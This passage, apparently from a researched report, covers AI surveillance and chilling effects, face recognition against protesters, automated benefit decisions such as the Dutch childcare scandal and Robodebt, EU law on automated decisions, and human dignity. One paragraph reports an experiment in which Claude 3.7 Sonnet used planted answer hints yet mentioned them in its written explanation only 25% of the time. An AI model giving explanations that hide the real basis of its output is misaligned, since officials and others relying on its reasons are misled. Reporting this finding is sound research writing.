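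Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that well-informed people know better which opinions are dangerous. But people who followed only domestic media were less willing to answer overall, so the effect on them may have been smaller because many were already keeping quiet. Following foreign media also does not necessarily make someone a critic of the government, since the category included Russian and Chinese outlets.

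Promising encryption did not make people more willing to answer. One explanation Karpa considers is that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. Another is that the promise may have sounded too much like the ordinary instructions. Some participants may also not have believed it. The experiment therefore shows only that a short promise of encryption did not undo existing caution, not that encryption is useless to dissidents.

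Silence can also mislead a government or its opponents about public opinion. In the group with ordinary instructions, 25.1% called the invasion justified and 43.3% called it unjustified, so supporters made up 37% of those who gave an opinion. After the reminder, the share calling it unjustified fell by 4.2 points while the share calling it justified rose slightly, and supporters made up 40%. The change is too uncertain to rely on by itself, but it shows how a poll could overstate support for an official position without anyone changing their mind. People who oppose a policy may then think fewer others agree with them than actually do.

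### From reminders to behaviour

Neither experiment tested AI surveillance. Festic and Karpa varied what people read about monitoring, while the actual monitoring stayed the same. Participants in the comparison groups also lived with cameras, tracking and news about both, so the experiments measure only the effect of one more reminder. The difference between a watched society and an unwatched one could be much larger than that effect, or smaller if people soon forget about surveillance they can't see.

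In June 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong with broad bans on secession and subversion. To study how people responded, Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, checked whether tweets from 2019 were still online. Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely as a control group to have deleted old posts, and over a third more likely to have deleted or restricted their accounts. Hong Kong users also wrote less about political topics that mainland platforms censor, and this decline continued into 2022.

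These effects look larger than those of the experiments, although the measures differ too much for an exact comparison. In the law's first six months, police arrested at least 100 people under it, at least 24 of them on charges related to speech. In the formula's terms, the authorities had lowered tolerance and raised severity at the same time, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of any change in surveillance. Other researchers surveyed 504 Hong Kong residents before and after the law and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government were more afraid, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement. Some people who fear surveillance evidently look for safer ways to take part.

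### Face recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police forces began buying face recognition in large quantities in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether unrest led to these purchases and whether the purchases reduced unrest. It matched reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts across China's prefectures, the administrative areas below the province.

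Simply comparing places with more and less face recognition would be misleading. Police in restless places buy more of it, so the technology might appear to cause unrest, and a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on police policy. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.

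The study has three steps:

1. *Unrest leads to purchases.* When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Using only the part of unrest that the weather predicted, the effect was between 0.35 and 0.38.
2. *Purchases weaken later unrest.* The researchers compared places with similar weather but different amounts of face recognition. Protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of it.
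3. *Contracts help the companies.* Two years after their first police contract following local unrest, companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included products for commercial customers.

The second step depends on how the technology changes the effect of the weather. With all quantities measured in standard deviations, the basic estimate is

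effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

where AI is how far the police's stock of face recognition contracts exceeds the average. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher it is 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without face recognition made no clear difference, which fits the idea that footage is of little use until something reads it.

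Two checks make the conclusion more credible. Face recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals did not weaken unrest, so the result is probably not due to some places being more modern. Past unrest by itself also did not change how a place responded to the weather. But police forces chose how much to buy, and the weather does not make that choice random. The basic estimate in the second step is also only marginally statistically significant, though it is stronger when the researchers adjust for differences in population.

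The study also does not show why unrest fell. Police may have arrested organisers, people may have stayed at home out of fear, or both. Its measure of unrest comes from news reports in a country that censors the press, although the researchers say that censors generally leave local unrest alone and that counts from another source were similar. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They could not observe the political motive for a contract directly, so they inferred it from the contract's timing.

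Companies that won such police contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in places with similar levels of unrest, a large difference because exporting was rare. A follow-up paper by the same four economists, "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find this pattern for AI imports from the United States. The imports from China coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions but may not have caused them, because governments that are becoming more repressive may buy more surveillance technology.

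Democracies also buy Chinese "safe city" systems. Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia each spent more than $350 million on them, according to African Digital Rights Network figures cited in *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society* (2026), a report by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups.

### Documented use against dissent

The most extensive known system is in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines information from checkpoints, phones and officers' reports. The system flagged lawful behaviour, such as avoiding one's neighbours, as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year,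 the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the detention camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. Few people will risk an open protest when the police can detain them for so little.

Some monitoring reaches Uyghurs' supporters abroad. Hussain and Vincent describe how people whose accounts OpenAI banned in February 2025 had used ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. These users had also drafted sales material for their monitoring tool that described sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests overseas.

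Russian police use face recognition before protests as well as after them. In Glukhin v. Russia, the arrest followed the protest, but CIVICUS reports that police also stop people who joined earlier demonstrations from reaching new ones. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that face recognition cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. A separate Russian project, Oculus, automatically searches online content for banned material and helps officials monitor the people who share it.

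India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament in March 2020 that face recognition had identified more than 1,100 people involved in the previous month's deadly riots in Delhi, which followed protests against a new citizenship law. Looking for rioters is ordinary policing, but the search used photos from voter and driving licence records, which also included people who had marched peacefully. Delhi police later told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaigning group, that they treat a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. Like Robert Dillon's 93%, that score is not the probability that the match is correct.

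Six US agencies also used face recognition on images of the protests and unrest after the police killing of George Floyd, according to a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The agencies said they were looking for people suspected of crimes. The "Catch and Revoke" programme for foreign students came closer to punishing opinions. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech, and found that they had intended to chill such speech. The case concerned the whole policy rather than AI's part in it.

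These cases show that governments use AI to find critics, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other people stay silent as a result. In a CIVICUS survey of civil society groups, 56% of respondents were concerned about AI surveillance online and 50% about AI surveillance in public places. The respondents do not represent the general public, and people can be concerned about surveillance without giving up an activity because of it.

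The threat of identification does not always keep people away. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify and fine those who attended. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people joined the march in Budapest that June, far more than in previous years, and the police then announced that they would not penalise participants. Each marcher was safer because so many others came, an effect that the formula for one person deciding alone leaves out.

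### The argument that AI surveillance stops social change

The writers most worried about chilling effects think that small experiments miss the greatest danger. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier give an argument with four steps:

1. AI surveillance will soon detect most breaches of rules, link them to the person responsible and alert the authorities.
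2. People who expect this will avoid anything risky or unconventional, not just crimes.
3. Moral progress depends on people who try out ways of living that are still illegal or widely condemned.
4. So widespread AI surveillance would prevent moral progress.

Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were both once illegal and widely thought immoral. People broke the rules, others saw that the results were acceptable, opinion changed, and the law followed. If the police had caught every early offender, there might have been nobody to learn from.

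This goes beyond chilling effects as defined above, because the people in these examples were breaking the law, and cameras that stopped them would have been deterring crime as intended. Penney and Schneier argue that a society needs some crimes to go undetected because it can't know in advance which of its laws are mistaken. That is harder to defend than a right to lawful protest, since imperfect enforcement also protects people who drive drunk or beat their partners.

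Self-censorship starts with people predicting whether they will be caught. Penney and Schneier cite a Chinese man, Lao Duan, who could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him, and a billboard at a junction displayed his face, name and identity number beside a message calling him untrustworthy. This single case does not show that software can enforce every rule everywhere, and the problems of false alerts and follow-up costs discussed earlier also apply. But the authorities would not need to catch everyone to deter people who believe they might be caught.

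The experiments in Switzerland and Kazakhstan support only a weak form of the second step. Most people did not go silent after a reminder, and some Swiss participants became more comfortable. Penney could reply that surveillance changes people gradually. In an interview described in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), he said that the feeling of having a permanent digital profile shapes "the baseline of how we live". An experiment that adds a reminder to that baseline could not detect such a change. The reply is fair, but it also means the experiments cannot count as evidence for the larger claim.

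Small average effects could still matter if they fall mainly on the people who start social movements, because losing a few organisers may hurt a movement more than losing many supporters. The effects were uneven in Karpa's study, where well-informed respondents reacted most.

The third step is true of some reforms but not all. Many reformers worked openly through courts, newspapers and elections. Strict enforcement can even speed up repeal. If the police had fined every marijuana user, including the children of legislators, voters might have rejected the law sooner. Strict enforcement would have helped gay people in the 1950s much less, because they were a small minority and could lose their jobs and families if exposed. The argument is strongest for small, unpopular groups that need privacy before they can safely seek support.

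Penney and Schneier say social progress would be "impossible" under AI surveillance. East Germany is a useful test of this claim because its secret police watched people closely with older methods. Surveillance there destroyed careers and broke up dissident groups, but East Germany decriminalised sex between men in 1968, a year before West Germany, and mass protests helped bring down the government in 1989. Penney and Schneier consider the East German methods archaic next to modern AI, so the comparison does not refute them, but it suggests that "impossible" is too strong. It is more defensible to conclude that AI surveillance would slow social change, especially change that begins with conduct most people condemn.

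Penney and Schneier accept that governments can still choose otherwise, and propose bans on face recognition, limits on keeping data, restrictions on the most invasive uses of AI, and breaking up close alliances between governments and technology companies. Some supporters of surveillance see its effect on behaviour as a benefit. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle has said that constant recording would keep citizens on their best behaviour.

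### The argument that repression needs willing people

The cost argument discussed earlier holds that surveillance used to be too expensive to apply to everyone. A related argument, with a longer history, concerns consent. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and depends on his subjects for the rest. Hannah Arendt made a similar point about violence in 1970, and added that robot soldiers could change it by eliminating the human factor. Applied to surveillance as well as force, the argument has these premises:

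1. A ruler cannot watch, identify and punish large numbers of people alone, and needs many others to do it.
2. Those people can refuse, work slowly, warn the targets, leak documents or change sides.
3. The risk that they will do so limits how much repression a ruler can order.
4. AI can do much of their work, and it does not refuse on grounds of conscience.
5. So AI weakens that limit.

In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. Large security forces were ready, but the officials and commanders in the city did not order them to attack. The NSA also depended on people to run its computers, which allowed Edward Snowden to reveal its mass surveillance. A system that needed fewer people would have fewer who could expose it.

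The first objection is that the need for people was never a reliable safeguard. East Germany found plenty of officers and informers, and was limited more by labour than by conscience. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) notes that older surveillance states could keep files on only a little more than a third of their people. Low-level officials also used their discretion to take bribes, settle scores and abuse prisoners, so replacing them removes some cruelty as well as some mercy. This objection weakens the third premise but does not refute it, because a safeguard that often fails can still matter in a crisis, as it did in Leipzig.

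The fourth premise has some support from China. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs. These forces still hired police officers, though. Software can find protesters, but people still have to arrest them, guard the prisons and judge any trials.

Governments need people to carry out punishments, and AI weakens this limit most for penalties that require few people. A few officials can cancel thousands of visas without meeting anyone, whereas breaking up a crowd takes hundreds of officers, any of whom might hesitate.

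A model by Daymude and colleagues helps show why the cost of punishment matters. In their simulations, an authority adjusts its policy in small steps to limit both dissent and the cost of punishing it. In one run with 100,000 simulated people, punishing nearly everyone would have been too costly at first, so the authority became more tolerant until it allowed all dissent. It then gradually tightened its rules, and people dissented a little less at each step. How fast the authority suppressed dissent, and whether it succeeded, depended heavily on how much punishment people were willing to endure early on. If AI halved the cost of each punishment, the authority would act as though it cared twice as much about dissent, so early defiance would deter it less.

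Another objection is that AI makes rulers depend on new people, such as the engineers who build and maintain the systems. These people are fewer than the officers and clerks whose work AI replaces, but harder to train. AI companies can also refuse to cooperate. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon found other suppliers within months. A government can also use a model whose weights anyone can download, without needing a company to agree to each use.

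AI systems, too, could refuse to help with repression if their developers trained them to. Current models do not refuse reliably, as Hussain and Vincent's test of ChatGPT showed, and a government that controls a model can retrain it to comply. Refusals may therefore hinder a small police force or a private stalker more than a state with its own engineers.

The claim that AI reduces a ruler's need for cooperation is more convincing than the claim that AI removes it. A ruler who can identify every protester still needs people to make arrests, but may need fewer of them and can choose the most loyal.

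## Automated decisions and the right to reasons and appeal

A government needs officers to arrest a protester, but it can stop someone's benefit by changing a database entry. Fair process rules exist to catch mistakes in such decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because people without an income can't wait months for an appeal.

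Suppose a letter tells a woman that her housing benefit has stopped. Most legal systems would give her some version of five protections, and an automated system can defeat each of them.

| Protection | What it gives her | How an automated system can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She knows that someone is making a decision about her | Software scores her without telling her, or sends the letter to an old address |
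| Reasons | She learns which facts and rules counted | Officials see only a score that nobody can explain |
| Hearing | She can answer before the decision takes effect | The payment stops at once, and the online form has no space for her explanation |
| Impartial decider | Someone with no stake in the result considers her case | The model learned from biased decisions, or the agency gains money from refusals |
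| Correction | Someone reverses the mistake and repairs the damage | Staff fix her record, but the same rule keeps producing the mistake for other people |

The legal scholar Danielle Citron warned in "Technological Due Process" (2008) that programmers can accidentally change a law's meaning when they turn it into code, and that the software then applies their version to everyone.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

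The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households received this allowance when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters. The software only chose which applications staff would check, although people often describe the scandal as a failure of AI.

The benefits office used a risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, explained how it worked:

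1. Staff supplied thousands of past applications that they had found to be correct or incorrect.
2. The model weighted indicators, such as income and the distance between home and nursery, by how well they separated the two kinds.
3. It gave each new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05.
4. The office held back payments or increases for the highest scores, and employees checked those applications by hand.

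One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this unnecessary and discriminatory. Nationality could not trigger a check by itself, and it lost most of its predictive value over time. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), employees checked about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019. These checks covered both housing and childcare allowances. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

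An employee made every final decision, but the employees did not know the score or why the office had picked a parent, so they could not have explained the selection to her.

Under the law, small mistakes could lead to ruinous debts. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000, and she paid only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The tax authority might have reclaimed about €170 under a proportionate rule, but the "all or nothing" approach allowed it to reclaim the full €10,000. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused her a personal repayment plan, so she had to repay about €417 a month for two years.

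*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, traced this all-or-nothing approach to choices by lawmakers, officials and judges. In 2004 government advisers recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases, but ministers refused because they thought the benefits office should run like a machine. Officials later stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents at suspect childcare agencies before investigating them individually. The office had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. Administrative courts upheld the approach until October 2019.

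The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, so it did not assess how much the model contributed. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the use of data to fight fraud had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment, and blamed all three branches of government. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the law and the officials determined how harshly those people were treated, so a fairer model would have spread the harsh treatment more evenly without reducing its severity.

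DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Her fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that number does not show how many removals the debts caused.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to parliament. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. Courts had imposed 17,937 deadlines on the compensation office for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them.

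A newspaper investigation found that the ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be nearly half of the total, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry is not reclaiming the money, but the extra cases delayed help for real victims. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government warned it might miss its target of finishing redress by the end of 2027. Redress may also have to cover victims' children, because a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about that ruling on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

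### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, which operated from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software. It looked for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. The tax office had annual income figures, but benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the system divided the annual figure by 26 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system spread his annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it counted A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when he was unemployed. He had to prove otherwise, possibly for work he had done five years earlier. If he could not, the department demanded money back.

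This calculation broke the law, which required officials to look at what people earned in the fortnight concerned. Dutch officials had applied a harsh law strictly, whereas the Australian system replaced the legal rule with a simpler one. It also removed the employee who used to examine each mismatch. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year.

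*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a public inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

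People could appeal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first level of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in place. The Ombudsman, who could have examined the formula, declared the scheme lawful in 2017 after a senior official intentionally misled the investigation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, quotes the commissioner's dismay that four oversight bodies did nothing to hinder the scheme.

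The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and later cancelled every debt based on averaging. The New Daily (2023) put the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The anti-corruption commission found two officials corrupt and cleared four other people, but it referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

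The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone subject to an automated decision, a plain-language explanation, published algorithms and a body with the power to audit them. An audit of the scheme's averaging formula would probably have helped more than any number of individual appeals.

### Language models in official decisions

Newer systems can read evidence and write about it, which neither the Dutch model nor Robodebt could do. Most prepare a decision that a person then signs.

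Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarises interviews with asylum seekers. In its 2025 evaluation, the tool saved officials 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An asylum claim can depend on one sentence about a threat. If the summary omits that sentence, the official may never see it, and an applicant who doesn't know about the summary cannot correct the omission.

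In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states involving Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Companies use AI to review certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must approve each refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, an incentive similar to the one at the Dutch benefits office.

Police use language models to draft reports from body camera audio. A test in Heber City, Utah, produced a report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. An invented threat or a missing denial would be harder to notice. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that a leading product, Axon's Draft One, did not keep its first draft, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words came from the officer. California passed a law that year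 requiring police to keep the first draft and disclose the use of AI.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating and says employers make the decisions. American employers generally don't have to give rejected applicants reasons, so most of these applicants can't find out what the software did.

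### The right in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When the exception is for a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

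An organisation may be able to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice limited this option in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

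The SCHUFA ruling would be awkward to apply to the Dutch risk model, because employees did not see the score and so could hardly have drawn on it when they judged an application. But a high score automatically delayed payment, sometimes for months, and a parent could argue that the delay was itself a significant decision.

In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how their data was actually used in an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet could, for instance, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs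 the competing interests.

Explanations of that kind suit a credit score, because someone can change one figure and run the calculation again. Language models are harder to explain. They can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, but that reason may not be the real one. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written explanation mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. An official who asks a chatbot why it recommended a refusal could pass on a false reason in good faith. Changing one fact in the case and rerunning it many times would be a better check.

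In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague made a similar demand for openness, based on the right to private life. It struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to find people who might be committing fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The state had kept the risk model secret, so residents could not defend themselves against a risk report and judges could not check whether the system discriminated. The judgment stopped the search for suspects itself, so it also protected people who had not yet been subject to a decision, whom Article 22 does not cover.

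Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits the automation of most decisions that significantly affect people, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People keep the right to be told about the decision, to respond, and to ask for human review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to clarify that companies may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. Both changes make it more important that human review after the decision works.

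### How well people check machines

Several experiments suggest that reviewers miss many mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

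Suppose a system makes 100,000 benefit decisions and gets 5,000 wrong. If reviewers did as badly as the mammogram readers, they would leave 2,700 people with a wrong decision if they caught 46% of the mistakes, and 4,000 if they caught 20%. But a benefits file, unlike a mammogram, often contains documents that could expose a mistake.

In a 2025 study, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI system. People chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

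Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found more encouraging results in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the largest were civil servants. People did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers think this is because the recent benefits scandal had made them alert to discrimination.

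Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that child welfare workers in Pennsylvania often noticed when a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores, and were more likely to override those scores than correct ones. They had the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they could form their own opinion.

Human review therefore seems to work best when reviewers have independent information and enough time, and can disagree without being penalised. A reviewer's signature is not evidence that these conditions were met, as shown by the detectives who arrested people after false face matches. Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that agencies should have to show that their reviewers can do the job before relying on them. Agencies could test this by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.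 Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

### The case for automated decisions

Defenders of automation reply that human officials are a poor standard of fairness. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Both judges could give respectable reasons in each case, and no applicant could have learned of the disparity from her own file.

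In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with those of a machine learning model. They estimated that using the model could cut missed court appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people with no more missed appearances. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Still, the possible reduction in jailing is too large to dismiss, and leaving every decision to humans also harms people.

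Investigators can also audit a model in ways that would be impossible with people, such as giving it thousands of invented applications that differ only in nationality and counting the refusals. Few offices have tested their human investigators as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* described the tests in 2025. The first version of the model wrongly flagged foreigners too often. Engineers adjusted it, but in a live trial it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and the city abandoned it.

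The argument from auditing is persuasive only if someone independent can audit the system and act on the findings. The Dutch state kept SyRI's model secret, and Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. A missed mistake can also do more harm when decisions are automated, because it can affect far more people than one biased judge would. Robodebt's faulty formula affected 433,000 Australians.

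However, a uniform mistake is easier to undo than a series of separate ones. Because Robodebt used the same unlawful formula for everyone, the government could identify and cancel all the debts the formula had produced. Dutch parents were harmed by many separate decisions by officials, and the state is still working out what happened to each family. For routine decisions with clear rules, a published and audited formula with a well-staffed appeals office may well be fairer than unaided officials. The case is weaker for decisions that depend on credibility or hardship, where rules cannot list in advance everything that might matter. Even someone who accepts all of this could hold that judgment by a machine is degrading in itself.

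In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing much larger decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives at Meta and OpenAI had defended human control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI must remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Deciding whether a family keeps its childcare allowance fits both of Amodei's categories, because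 it is both a routine task for the office and an exercise of government power over the family.

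## Human dignity: what the idea adds and where it is disputed

People who call a machine's judgment degrading usually mean that it violates human dignity. Philosophers and judges have explained dignity in at least four ways, and a practice that violates dignity under one explanation may not under another.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. A thing has a price if something of equal value could replace it. Nothing could replace a person this way, because people set their own goals and can judge what is right. Kant concluded that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not *merely* as a means, since the driver agreed to the trip for her own reasons. If he pays with a forged note, he does treat her merely as a means, because she cannot agree to what is really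 happening.

German judges turned Kant's idea into law. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, makes dignity inviolable, and the courts take this to mean that the state may not treat anyone as a "mere object". They ask whether a measure denies that the person is a subject with rights and a will of her own. The rule is vague, as the Federal Constitutional Court admitted in 1970. A tax demand, for example, ignores the taxpayer's will, but hardly anyone thinks it violates dignity.

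In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that dignity is a high rank that everyone now holds. That rank once belonged to nobles, who could expect a hearing and were exempt from some degrading punishments. Modern law extends such treatment to everyone, for instance by letting defendants answer the charges against them.

Avishai Margalit's *The Decent Society* (1996) approaches dignity by examining how it is violated. It defines humiliation as anything that gives a person a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. People can feel humiliated without such a reason, as a guest might over a poor seat at dinner, or have one and feel nothing because they have grown used to contempt. Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people.

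### Dignity and personal data

In 1983 West Germany planned to question its whole population about their work, homes and religion, and to fine anyone who refused to answer. Local authorities could use the answers to correct their registers of residents. Statistical offices could also give ministries and municipalities records without names.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) derives a right over personal data from dignity, roughly as follows:

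1. The constitution protects the dignity of people who decide freely how to live.
2. People cannot decide freely if they have no idea what others know about them.
3. Computers can store facts indefinitely and combine them into nearly complete profiles that the people concerned cannot check.
4. So people have a right, in principle, to decide who receives their personal data and how it is used.

The judges called this *informational self-determination*. They supported the second step with an early version of the chilling-effect argument, writing that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at an assembly may stay away.

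The state can limit this right for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate law. The judges therefore let the census questions stand, though they demanded more safeguards, such as deleting names as early as possible and keeping census takers away from their own neighbourhoods. They struck down the transfers of census data to registers, ministries and municipalities, largely because citizens could not tell how the authorities would use their answers.

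The judges also set a stricter limit, that the state may not catalogue people's whole personalities, even from anonymous data, because this is incompatible with human dignity and would reduce a person to a "mere information object". The census stayed within that limit because its answers alone could not produce such a profile. The judges warned that linking the answers to other official records, for instance through a single identification number, would change their assessment. In 2026, the AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to names without such a number, so data that seemed safe in 1983 may no longer be safe.

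### Why dignity is never weighed

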